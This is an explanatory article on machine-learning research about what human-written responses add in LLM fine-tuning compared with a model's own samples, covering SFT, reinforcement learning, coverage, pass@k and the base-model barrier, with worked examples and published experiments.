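# Human-written responses in fine-tuning: what they add beyond a model's own outputs

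## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Its developers first pretrain it to predict an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of prompts and responses so that it answers questions, follows instructions or solves problems in the way they want. These responses can come from the model itself or from people, who are often paid by the developer to write them. Researchers disagree about whether human-written responses teach a model anything it could not have learned from its own, and some of the disagreement comes from treating separate questions as one.

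A developer might want to train a model on the prompt "A train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" The answer is 16:15. The developer needs a response to train on, which can come from at least four sources.

- A person writes: "Quarter past four. Twenty minutes takes you to three o'clock, and then there are 75 left."
- The developer samples from the model once and keeps whatever comes out: "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so the train arrives at 16:05."
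- The developer samples eight times, compares each result with an answer key, and keeps one that ends in 16:15.
- A larger, stronger model writes half a page. It converts the departure to minutes past midnight, adds 95, converts back, and checks the result by subtraction.

Any of these could enter the training stream, the sequence of prompts and responses that the developer uses to update the model's weights. The person's response and the larger model's response are demonstrations, which come from outside the model and which it learns to reproduce. The other two are the model's own samples. The answer key is a simple verifier, a procedure that checks a response. For code, the verifier would be a set of tests. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning in question, even if it has already had other training.

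### What training does with a response

The most direct thing to do with any of the four is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of a given target response, token by token. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ for the tokens of the target, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$. Training then pushes down the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

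In *What Should SFT Learn?*, Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026) write the same loss as an average over tokens, with a mask that leaves some tokens out. Each term is the surprisal of one token, which measures how improbable the token was under the model, in bits if the logarithm has base 2. A token with probability one half has a surprisal of one bit, and a token with probability one in a thousand has a surprisal of about ten. Because token probabilities multiply, the sum of the surprisals is minus the logarithm of the probability of the complete response. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as an average per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

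The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the target's exact tokens in order, predicting each one from the target's own earlier tokens. It does not measure truth, so training on the second response above makes "16:05" more likely, just as training on the third makes "16:15" more likely. It does not measure meaning either. If the target opens with "Quarter past four", any probability the model places on "16:15" at that point does nothing to lower the loss. *On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the update toward each token as proportional to how unlikely the model was to produce it. Most of a human response's effect in training therefore comes from the places where the person's wording differs from what the model would usually write.

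The SFT loss also doesn't depend on where the target came from. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) makes this central to its argument. Over a whole dataset, minimising the loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the distribution of the demonstrations and that of the model. A model that minimised this perfectly would respond as the source does, mistakes included. The source can be a person, a search procedure, a filter on the model's own samples, or a stronger model, in which case the training is called distillation.

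Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model using scores instead of target responses. The developer samples responses from the model, scores them, and updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The score might come from the answer key. For prompts without a key, such as a request for a consoling letter, people can judge which of two responses is better. Training on these judgements is called preference-based fine-tuning. Some versions train on each pair directly, increasing the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Others first train a reward model to predict the judgements, then use its scores for RL. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used both demonstrations and judgements to build InstructGPT, its early instruction-following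 model. The developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations from human labelers, trained a reward model on the labelers' comparisons, and then ran RL using that reward model.

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from RL, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the action is the next token. On-policy data comes from the current model, while off-policy data comes from any other source, including people, other models and older versions of the same model. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the whole field by this distinction, on the grounds that it determines which situations the model is trained in. The survey separates this from the distinction between offline and online training, which concerns whether the dataset is fixed in advance or grows during training.

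The difference between on-policy and off-policy data is a matter of degree. A model's own sample is on-policy when the developer draws it, but becomes less so as training changes the model over thousands of updates. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the degree adjustable by refreshing the pool of samples once every $S$ gradient steps, so that $S = 1$ is fully on-policy and larger values are progressively less so. The term SFT specifies the loss but not the source of the data, so SFT can be on-policy or off-policy. Zhao and colleagues class it as off-policy, which fits the usual practice, but *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) applies it to correct responses that the current model has just produced.

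### Author, probability and selection

The person's answer about the train differs from the model's own unselected sample in more than who wrote it. The person's wording is probably less likely under the model, and someone asked the person for a correct answer, whereas nobody looked at the sample. If a developer trains one copy of the model on each kind of response and the copy trained on human responses does better, any of these differences could be the reason.

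Whether a person or a machine wrote a response is only loosely related to how probable that response is under the model being trained. If the person had written "14:40 plus 1 hour 35 minutes is 16:15", the model might well have produced the same sentence within a few tries, and as a training target it would be hard to distinguish from one of the model's own samples. The larger model's half page is machine-written but can still be far off-policy for a small model that never checks anything by subtraction. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, argue that learning depends partly on how "familiar" a response is, as measured by perplexity, and that other models' outputs tend to be more familiar to a model than human answers are. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) treats it as a reasonable assumption "in most cases" that a model gives its own samples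 higher probability than outside ones.

Low probability is ambiguous. A model that gives the right time on every attempt, but always writes it in digits, may assign a low probability to "Quarter past four". *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that perplexity ignores other wordings of the same answer, so it can make a response look less familiar to the model than its content is. Gu and colleagues raise a harder problem with single tokens. An improbable token may be a mismatch that the model would be better off not copying, or it may be the decision that the demonstration exists to teach. For example, the person's second sentence starts with "Twenty". If the model rarely opens that way, the probability alone doesn't show whether the difference is a matter of phrasing or the first step of a useful method (go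 to the next full hour, then add the rest).

Selection also adds information. The third response entered the training data because someone checked it against an answer key that came from outside the model. People who write demonstrations also select, since they discard answers they believe are wrong. So a comparison of "human" with "self-generated" data may be a comparison of checked with unchecked data. Li and Liu similarly consider comparisons of SFT with RL ill-defined until someone specifies where the demonstrations came from.

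Much of the research on demonstrations uses responses from a stronger model instead of a person, because they are cheap to produce in bulk. Good results from these studies support the claim that outside responses can add something. They are weaker evidence about human-written responses, because people's answers usually differ more from those of the model being trained, and people may know things that no model does.

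### Facts, skills and behaviour

"Knowledge" is too broad a word for what a response might teach. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute much of the confusion in this debate to the lack of agreed definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities", which makes supporters' arguments look unrelated and gives critics an easy target. Dividing what a response might teach into facts, skills and behaviour removes some of this confusion.

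A fact here means something the model cannot work out from what it already has. Thinking Machines gives the example of a company's internal documents, which a pretrained model of any size has never seen and can only guess at. Drawing more samples only produces more guesses. A verifier could pick out the right guess if the model produced it, which will happen soon for a yes-or-no question but may never happen for a name or a sum of money. Besides, whoever built the verifier must already have known the fact and could have written it down.

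A skill, by contrast, is a procedure for getting from a question to an answer, such as adding 40 minutes to 2:30. A model may be able to do every step without reliably putting them together. When one of its samples is correct, a simple check can often confirm it, and the person who supplies the check doesn't need to know how to solve the problem. So a model might be able to improve at a skill without seeing a demonstration.

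Behaviour is what a model does by default, out of everything it can do. It includes how long the model's answers are, whether it shows its working, what tone it takes and when it refuses. Pretraining text contains both curt and chatty answers, and a base model can usually produce either, but it has no indication of which the developer wants. A demonstration can provide that, but so can a judgement between two samples or sometimes a sentence in the prompt.

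The answer may not be the same for all of these, because they differ in whether sampling can produce the right response and whether anyone can easily recognise it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) makes part of the same distinction. It treats "skill learning" and "knowledge acquisition" as separate problems, and for the second it uses events that happened after the model's training data ended. A single response can combine all of these. The person's reply about the train contains a trick and a conversational manner, and it would also contain a fact if it mentioned that the 14:40 always leaves late. The model could need one of these and already have the rest.

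### The main views

On one view, demonstrations can teach a model responses that it would not reach by sampling. RL learns from the model's own samples, so it cannot reward a response that never appears among them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that RL on reasoning problems stays within the capacity of the base model, whereas distillation introduces new reasoning patterns (the demonstrations there come from a stronger model, not from people). Gu and colleagues describe the advantage as coverage, because a fixed set of demonstrations can contain strategies that the model would rarely try. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), make the narrower claim that distillation extends capability only when it carries new knowledge, and that new reasoning patterns alone raise accuracy without extending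 capability. Since a language model gives almost every sequence some probability, a response is out of reach only in the sense that the model cannot produce it within a realistic budget of sampling and search. Li and Liu call what the model can produce within that budget its accessible support.

Others hold that fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. They usually cite the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues quote as the claim that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". They support it by arguing that a model can adapt to a new task after very few examples, after changes to very few of its parameters, or with a good enough prompt and no change to its weights. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no post-training method can exceed the limit set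 by pretraining. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising through a great deal of fine-tuning, which would be odd if the model already had the ability. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) goes further, arguing that even a model with no pretraining can reach non-trivial performance through post-training alone, though its limitations section acknowledges that the chosen tasks depend little on knowledge of the world.

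Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to make the hypothesis precise by defining the complexity of a task, at a given level of performance, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. The hypothesis is then that for many tasks this length is large without the pretrained model and small when the program can use the model's weights. This definition is an improvement because it treats examples, parameter changes and prompts as programs, so their lengths can be compared. But even a short program can contain information the model lacked. A ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits, so a few kilobytes can hold several hundred of them, and a model that had never seen those numbers could not have produced them reliably from its own samples. The elicitation view is most plausible for behaviour and least plausible for facts.

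People who hold a third position accept that demonstrations can teach a model, but worry about the side effects of training on them. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that SFT on demonstrations, because it is off-policy, leads to forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through training on something new, and that training on the model's own samples largely avoids this. Thinking Machines adds that a model trained on demonstrations practises only in situations that its teacher gets into. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never have made, it ends up in a situation it hasn't practised, and its errors can compound. People who hold this position generally still want to use the demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues propose self-distillation, in which the model makes predictions with the demonstration in its prompt, then learns to make the same predictions without it.

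These positions conflict less than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues allow that SFT sometimes makes new behaviour reachable and sometimes only shifts probability among behaviours that were already reachable, depending on what the data adds to what the model had. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the question can't be answered without knowing the state of the base model. If complete solutions already appear among its samples, RL can amplify them. If the model can carry out every step separately but almost never combines them, RL may stall because it has no success to reward, and some supervised examples of the full solution could get it moving. If the steps themselves are missing, supervised data probably has to come first. Qu's scheme is meant for reasoning tasks and doesn't transfer neatly to facts, which often have no steps to combine. For skills, however, it replaces a dispute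 about methods with something one can try to measure before training, namely what the base model can already do and how many samples it needs to do it. Li and Liu call the result elicitation when training makes an accessible behaviour more reliable, and creation when it brings an inaccessible one within reach. Either can raise scores, so higher scores after fine-tuning don't show which one happened.

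## How to tell whether a model could have produced a response itself

Whether training on a human response creates a capability or only elicits one depends on what the base model could already do. The response's probability under the base model is easy to compute but nearly useless for determining this.

### Why the exact words are the wrong test

A tiny probability of sampling a response word for word doesn't mean the model couldn't have produced it, because almost any long text has a tiny probability, including the model's own. Suppose a person writes a 200-token response with a perplexity of 4 under the model. That is two bits per token, so the response carries 400 bits of surprisal and has a probability of $2^{-400}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-121}$. Nobody will ever sample it word for word. But if the model's own samples have a perplexity of 1.5, a 200-token sample still carries about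 117 bits, and a developer who drew it once would never see it again.

The test has to concern a class of responses that count as equivalent. If $C$ is the class, the number to look for is the total probability of its members,

$$p = \sum_{y \in C} \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which can be large even when every single member is astronomically unlikely. Researchers who study code generation ran into this early. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, argued against scoring a program by its resemblance to a reference solution, because a great many different programs do the same job. When they scored Codex's samples with BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. So they ran each program against a set of tests instead, which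 makes $C$ the class of all programs that pass.

The result depends on how someone chooses the class. For the question about the train, if $C$ contains every response that ends in 16:15, a decent model may produce one most of the time. If $C$ contains only responses that go to the next full hour and then add the rest, $p$ could be far smaller. A model can therefore be able to produce the human's answer without being likely to use the human's method. A class defined by the final answer alone also includes responses with bad reasoning and, for factual questions, lucky guesses. For a consoling letter, someone has to read the samples to estimate $p$.

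### Counting successes

Given $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ independent samples is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds on $p = 0.5\%$ of samples has about a 4% chance of at least one success in eight samples and about a 47% chance in 128. With $p = 3.5\%$, the chance is about 25% in eight samples and nearly 100% in 128. Both models look incapable if the developer samples once, but fairly capable after a few hundred samples.

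In practice nobody knows $p$ and it has to come from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew $n = 200$ programs per problem, counted the $c$ that passed, and worked out how often a random $k$ of the 200 would include at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Putting the observed success rate $c/n$ into the formula for pass@k gives an estimate that is too low on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the method needs independent draws from the model and an $n$ reasonably large relative to $k$. Treating the test cases passed by a single program as separate attempts violates the independence requirement.

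Repeated failures only put an upper bound on $p$. If a developer samples 128 times and sees no success, $p$ is probably below about 2.3% (at 95% confidence), but a model with $p = 0.5\%$ would give the same result slightly more than half the time. Bringing the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row. A report that "the model never got it right" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of samples.

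The sampling method matters too. A higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, usually makes a single attempt less likely to succeed but a set of attempts more varied. For one Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred. Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise a correct sample. A version of Codex that the researchers had fine-tuned on correct standalone functions solved 37.7% of their problems with one sample, and 77.5% with 100 samples and tests to pick out a correct one. When the researchers instead picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%, so this method often missed a correct sample when there was one.

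### Accessible support

Li and Liu build their distinction between elicitation and creation on this kind of finite budget. They start from RL with a penalty for drifting away from the base model $p_0$. For a reward $R$, training looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The solution is a reweighting of the base model,

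$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

with $Z(x)$ there only to make the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose correct responses earn 1, all others earn 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The exponential then multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that starts out correct 0.5% of the time ends up correct about 99% of the time, while one that starts at one in a million ends up at about 2%. The reward and $\beta$ are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often the base model was already correct.

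The formula is a little misleading because it gives the best possible $q$, which training may not find. With $p$ at one in a million, a realistic run may never sample a success to reward, and then the run won't reach even 2%. SFT on a demonstration doesn't have this problem because the developer supplies the response.

Li and Liu divide what post-training can do into four regimes. In demonstration-covered elicitation, the model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling and the training data cover it well. Much of instruction following, formatting and tone belongs here, and SFT and RL have much the same effect on it. In tail reweighting, the behaviour is rare on any one attempt but appears under repeated sampling. Training can then raise a benchmark score greatly without adding any response the model couldn't already produce. Barrier-crossing discovery concerns responses that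 depend on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, such as a long proof or a task that needs several tools in sequence. Ordinary sampling rarely gets through the whole chain, so training has to change how the model generates attempts, for instance by searching over partial solutions or rewarding good intermediate steps. The fourth regime covers unsupported behaviours, to which the base model gives no probability. Reweighting can't produce these, so the model needs new information.

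Taken literally, the unsupported regime is almost empty, so the classification depends mostly on what counts as accessible support. Li and Liu call this notion diagnostic and say that it has no unique estimator. Accessibility depends on the base model, the decoding method, how success is judged and the compute budget. A behaviour with $p = 0.5\%$ is in the tail for someone who draws 128 samples and practically absent for someone who draws eight. The line between a tail and a barrier isn't sharp either, because a chain of unlikely steps is also a response with a low probability. But the distinction implies that if the difficulty lies in the chain, partial credit for intermediate steps should help where a reward for the final result doesn't.

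### Setting the starting probability by hand

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. Their target was a 14-word film quotation comparing life to a box of chocolates, for which an exact match is the right test. Before RL began, they changed how likely each model was to produce it. They trained one copy of each model with SFT, using the quotation in 20% of the examples and other film lines in the rest. They trained a second copy to increase the quotation's loss until the model stopped producing it, and left a third copy unchanged.

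They then ran RL with a sparse reward, given only if the response contained the whole quotation and reduced if the response rambled. Separate runs used a dense reward based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the target, so a near miss received partial reward. The models came from the Qwen family, and the number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The results below are for the unmodified copies.

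| Unmodified model | Before RL | After RL, sparse reward | After RL, dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Under the sparse reward, the model that started near 3.5% learned the quotation almost perfectly after about 40 steps of little apparent progress, but the one that started near 0.5% did not. The pass@k figures suggest that this is because the second model was rewarded much less often. If a training step draws eight responses, the 3.5% model gets a reward in about one step out of four, and the 0.5% model in about one out of 25. Clay and colleagues say the second model failed entirely, which seems a bit strong given that its success rate rose twentyfold. It might have improved further in a longer run.

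The copies already trained with SFT on the quotation started between 8% and 43%, and the sparse reward raised them to between 92.5% and 100%. The suppressed copies stayed at zero. The strongest evidence for human-written responses comes from Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four. On its own, it never produced the line in 10,000 samples, and neither reward made any difference. After SFT on the human-written quotation, it produced the line 42.8% of the time, and RL raised that to 100%. But reciting a particular sentence is closer to knowing a fact than to having a skill, so this result may not generalise to reasoning.

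The quotation experiment supports the claim that the starting probability needed for RL to work depends on the reward. Clay and colleagues go further and conclude that a dense, accurate reward can teach behaviours with vanishing probability under the base model, which the table doesn't really support. Partial credit helped a model that started with a 0.48% chance of producing the quotation, enough to produce it at least once in 128 samples nearly half the time, but did nothing for the model that started at zero.

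They repeated the exercise on a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It asks for the number of integer pairs $(x, y)$ between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The equation describes two lines, which pass through 67 and 51 such pairs and share $(0,0)$, so the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.92% of samples before RL, 10.2% after RL with a sparse reward, and 92.2% after RL with a dense one. A copy first trained on a correct derivation went from 26.6% to 85.9% with the sparse reward and 86.7% with the dense one. The paper doesn't say who wrote the derivation. A suppressed copy scored zero before RL and after RL with either reward.

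There is no universal threshold, since 3.52% was plenty for the quotation but 3.92% was not enough here. The AIME figures are also rough because each comes from 128 samples. At that sample size, 3.92% is about five successes, and the true rate could be between about 1% and 9%. Even the rise to 10.2% could be partly luck.

For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter model judged each attempt against five milestones, including setting up the factorisation, counting the pairs on one line and subtracting the double-counted origin. Later milestones earned more, and an answer of 118 earned 0.6. Whoever wrote the milestones knew the solution, so the reward contained much of the information in a worked solution, in a form the model could use without copying anyone's wording. Clay and colleagues report that some of the resulting solutions took valid routes different from the derivation used for SFT,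 which is evidence that the model wasn't just reconstructing that derivation. But they trained and tested on a single problem, so we don't know whether the model got better at any others.

The suppressed copy never reached 117 under the dense reward, but its average reward climbed to about 0.6. Clay and colleagues take this as a sign that it was relearning the intermediate steps. They may be right, but 0.6 is also the reward for answering 118, so the copy may have settled on that answer.

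### Coverage, and the trouble with measuring it for people

Clay and colleagues present their sparse-reward results as support for the coverage principle, which comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*. They study Best-of-N sampling, in which one draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let $\pi$ be a source of good responses and $\hat\pi$ the model. The coverage profile is

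$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

the share of the source's responses that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the source. Despite the name, a low value is good. They prove that, with a number of samples proportional to $N$, Best-of-N falls short of the source's performance by an amount of about this size.

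The ratio makes the 400-bit response look less out of reach, because the person who wrote it was also very unlikely to choose exactly those words. If that person would have written that text with probability $2^{-390}$, the model's probability is only $2^{10}$ times lower, so something as good might turn up in about a thousand samples. But nobody knows the probability that a person would write a given text, and Chen, Huang and colleagues point out that the coverage profile can't in general be estimated for this reason. The exception is distillation, where the stronger model's probabilities are available. For human-written responses, coverage is a good description of what one would like to know, but it can't be measured.

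Perplexity is a poor substitute for coverage. It tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, while coverage depends on the ratio's upper tail. When Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of pass@N when $N$ was large. Their main theorem shows that next-token prediction, the pretraining objective, improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy (the average surprisal of the data). The guarantee also avoids the growth with response length that makes cross-entropy a bad guide for long texts.

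These results assume that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly, that prompts have the same distribution before and after post-training, and that the pretraining data already contains good responses to the task at a reasonable rate. The last assumption matters most here, because it excludes the cases in which a human demonstration would add something new. The analysis also measures coverage of the whole response. When only the final answer matters, a weaker form of coverage is enough, and measuring the full version understates the model's ability. The proof that coverage is necessary applies to Best-of-N, and the minimal conditions for RL are still an open question.

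### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves results about RL itself, for a much simpler kind of model. The model's internal features are fixed, training adjusts only a final linear layer, and each prompt has exactly one correct response. The results also require the correct token at every step to beat the alternatives by some margin. If the base model gives the correct response probability $\alpha$, the number of reward checks that RL needs grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. That is practical when $\alpha$ is 1%, but a model that guesses at random among $V$ possible tokens for $T$ steps has $\alpha = V^{-T}$. With $V = 10$ and $T = 20$, RL would need something like $10^{20}$ checks.

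Average success over many prompts depends on how bad the worst ones are, which the likelihood quantile measures. For an error rate below 5%, for example, prompts are ranked by the probability the base model gives to the right response, and the quantile is the probability for the prompt 5% of the way up from the bottom. If that probability is no better than chance, RL with a reward for the final result may need exponentially many checks. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier and show that, in the worst case, no other algorithm with the same information does much better.

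With a process reward, which confirms after every token whether the response is right so far, the number of checks grows with $V \times T$ rather than exponentially. In the example, $V \times T$ is 200. In a simulation with responses of 128 tokens, four of the 32 prompt types started with a probability of a correct response below $10^{-12}$. Only RL with process rewards raised those probabilities; RL with outcome rewards never did.

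It is unclear how much of this carries over to real models. Assuming one correct response per prompt brings back the exact-words test, so the exponential is probably too pessimistic for questions with many good answers. The process reward is too optimistic because it is never wrong. A developer who could query it freely could recover the correct response one token at a time, so providing such a reward is nearly the same as providing the demonstration.

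Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also tested Qwen3-8B and its base model on 500 mathematics problems, with 64 samples per problem. Both had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest problems, which they take as a sign that post-training hadn't expanded what the model could solve. But 64 failures only imply that $p$ is below about 4.6%, and post-training could have changed it considerably within that range.

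### Parts without the whole

The barrier results don't distinguish between the reasons a response might be improbable. Qu distinguishes steps that a model is missing from steps that it fails to combine, and includes an experiment that uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry, so 48213 becomes 78213. Each problem asks for a sequence of two to four operations that includes both kinds. Because the training examples come from this synthetic task, the results concern what a demonstration contains, not human wording.

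Qu trained three small models on both operations separately. All three then carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. RL with a reward for fully correct solutions left the two Qwen models at zero. When 100 examples of combined operations were added before RL, Qwen3-1.7B rose from zero to 6.4% on a single attempt, and RL then raised it to 45.2%. With 300 examples, it reached 75.1% before RL and 98.8% after.

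In Li and Liu's terms, the supervised examples created accessible support where 64 attempts had found none. At least after 100 examples, RL then did more than make existing solutions more likely, since the share of problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved within 64 attempts also rose from 18% to 48%. This bears on the dispute over whether RL can extend the set of problems a model solves when given many attempts (high $k$), but the evidence comes from a toy task.

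The third model, Gemma-3-1B, is the exception. It also had no successes on the test problems before RL, but RL without any combined examples raised its average to 47.6%. Qu later found in the logs that, before RL, the model had solved six of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. That could be as few as six successes in 128,000 samples, about a hundredth of the rate at which training with a sparse reward stalled for Clay and colleagues. A handful of early successes can apparently be enough if there are enough prompts. The test problems couldn't have revealed this because, at such a low rate, one would expect no successes in 9,600 samples.

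Testing the steps separately was less informative than one might hope. Models that had seen the second operation only inside 300 combined examples scored close to zero when Qu tested that operation alone, but they used it correctly in some full solutions, and RL also improved these models. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the steps predicts anything beyond what the rate of full solutions predicts. Measuring steps will be even harder on ordinary problems, where people can divide the same solution into steps in several ways.

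Qu also proposes measuring how often a model finishes correctly when given the first $t$ steps of a correct solution from a person, a stronger model or a program. The handoff curve plots this success rate against $t$. If the model almost never solves the problem alone but usually finishes once it has the first step, it probably has only that step to learn from the human response and could have written the rest itself. If the curve stays low until the last line, the model can't reliably produce most of the solution. However, the success rate may be low only because the model has to continue someone else's solution, when it could have solved the problem another way.

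## Where training on the model's own responses gets its information

If a model sometimes produces a good response, a developer can train it on its own samples instead of human-written demonstrations. But the samples come from probabilities the model already has, so it isn't obvious how it could learn anything from them. When it does, the new information must come from another part of the training procedure.

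### Why unselected samples cancel out

Suppose the model has only three possible responses to the question about the train. It gives "16:05" with probability 0.70, "15:35" with probability 0.299, and the correct "16:15" with probability 0.001. Behind each probability is a logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability by weighing it against the other scores. A training step on response $y$ changes the logit $z_j$ of response $j$ in proportion to

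$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y)}{\partial z_j} = \mathbf{1}[j = y] - \pi(j),$$

where the first term on the right is 1 if $j = y$ and 0 otherwise. SFT on a demonstration of "16:15" therefore pushes that logit up by 0.999 (times the learning rate), and pushes the logits of "16:05" and "15:35" down by 0.70 and 0.299.

If the developer trains on whatever the model samples, the sample is "16:05" 70% of the time, and its logit goes up by 0.30. The other 30% of the time, it goes down by 0.70, so the average change is $0.70 \times 0.30 - 0.30 \times 0.70 = 0$. The logit of "16:15" goes up by 0.999 once in a thousand samples and down by 0.001 in the other 999, which also averages zero. Common responses get frequent small increases and rare ones get occasional large increases, but in both cases the decreases cancel them exactly on average.

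This holds for any model, because its probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0.$$

Training a model on its own responses has no systematic effect, whether the responses are good or bad, unless their distribution differs from the model's own. The developer can create this difference by using a verifier to discard some of the samples, sampling at a different temperature, or giving the model extra context while it generates. The samples can also come from a model with different weights, such as an earlier or later version of the one being trained.

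The way the loss handles response length can also break the match. *A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the identity holds when the loss sums over the tokens of each response, but not necessarily when it averages over them, as the paper's own code does. If a model gives a one-token response with probability $p$ and a two-token response otherwise, averaging halves the longer response's contribution to the update. The expected update then favours the shorter response by $p(1-p)/2$, so a model could drift toward short answers even if nobody preferred them.

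RL uses a reward to break the match between the training responses and the model's own distribution. Suppose the model samples "16:15" with probability $p = 0.001$, and that answer gets a reward of 1 while everything else gets 0. The model then makes the same update as in SFT, but only when it samples "16:15". The expected push per sample is $0.001 \times 0.999$, or about 0.001, compared with 0.999 for the demonstration, which is exactly $1/p$ times as large. The developer can expect one success in about a thousand samples, and training on it has the same effect as training on the demonstration. The demonstration saves the developer from having to search for a correct response, but this saving shrinks quickly as the model improves, and at $p = 0.5$ the search takes only two samples on average.

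### How much a check can tell the model

If a developer keeps only the samples in some class $C$, such as the correct ones, each response in $C$ becomes $1/p$ times more probable, where $p$ is the model's original probability of producing a response in $C$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of this new distribution from the model is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A sample that passes the check therefore supplies about 10 bits at $p = 0.001$, one bit at $p = 0.5$, and almost none if the model was nearly certain to succeed.

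Failures use up samples too, so the average check gives much less than 10 bits. A yes-or-no verdict gives at most one bit, and at $p = 0.001$ it gives about 0.011 on average because the answer is nearly always no. Thinking Machines describes the same contrast more roughly, saying that RL teaches a roughly constant number of bits per attempt, while distillation teaches a number that grows with response length.

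A human response usually has far more surprisal than this, but most of it may be of no use. The surprisal splits exactly into two parts:

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(y)} = \log_2 \frac{1}{p} + \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(y \mid C)}.$$

The 200-token response from the previous section has 400 bits. If the model answers correctly once in a thousand tries, 10 of those bits specify that the response is correct, and the other 390 specify only which of the model's possible correct responses it is. SFT trains on all 400 in the same way.

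Some of those 390 bits may be useful information rather than style. Suppose the developer wants the model to solve the problem by going to the next full hour, and the model reaches the right answer that way only once in a million tries. If $C$ includes only those responses, the useful part is about 20 bits. An answer key can supply only the first 10 because it doesn't distinguish between methods. The human response also contains the other 10, mixed in with the person's wording.

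### Generating, checking and retraining

The simplest way to use a verifier is a loop:

1. Sample several responses to each problem in a collection.
2. Check every response and keep those that pass.
3. Fine-tune the model on the kept responses with the ordinary SFT loss.
4. Sample from the new model and start again.

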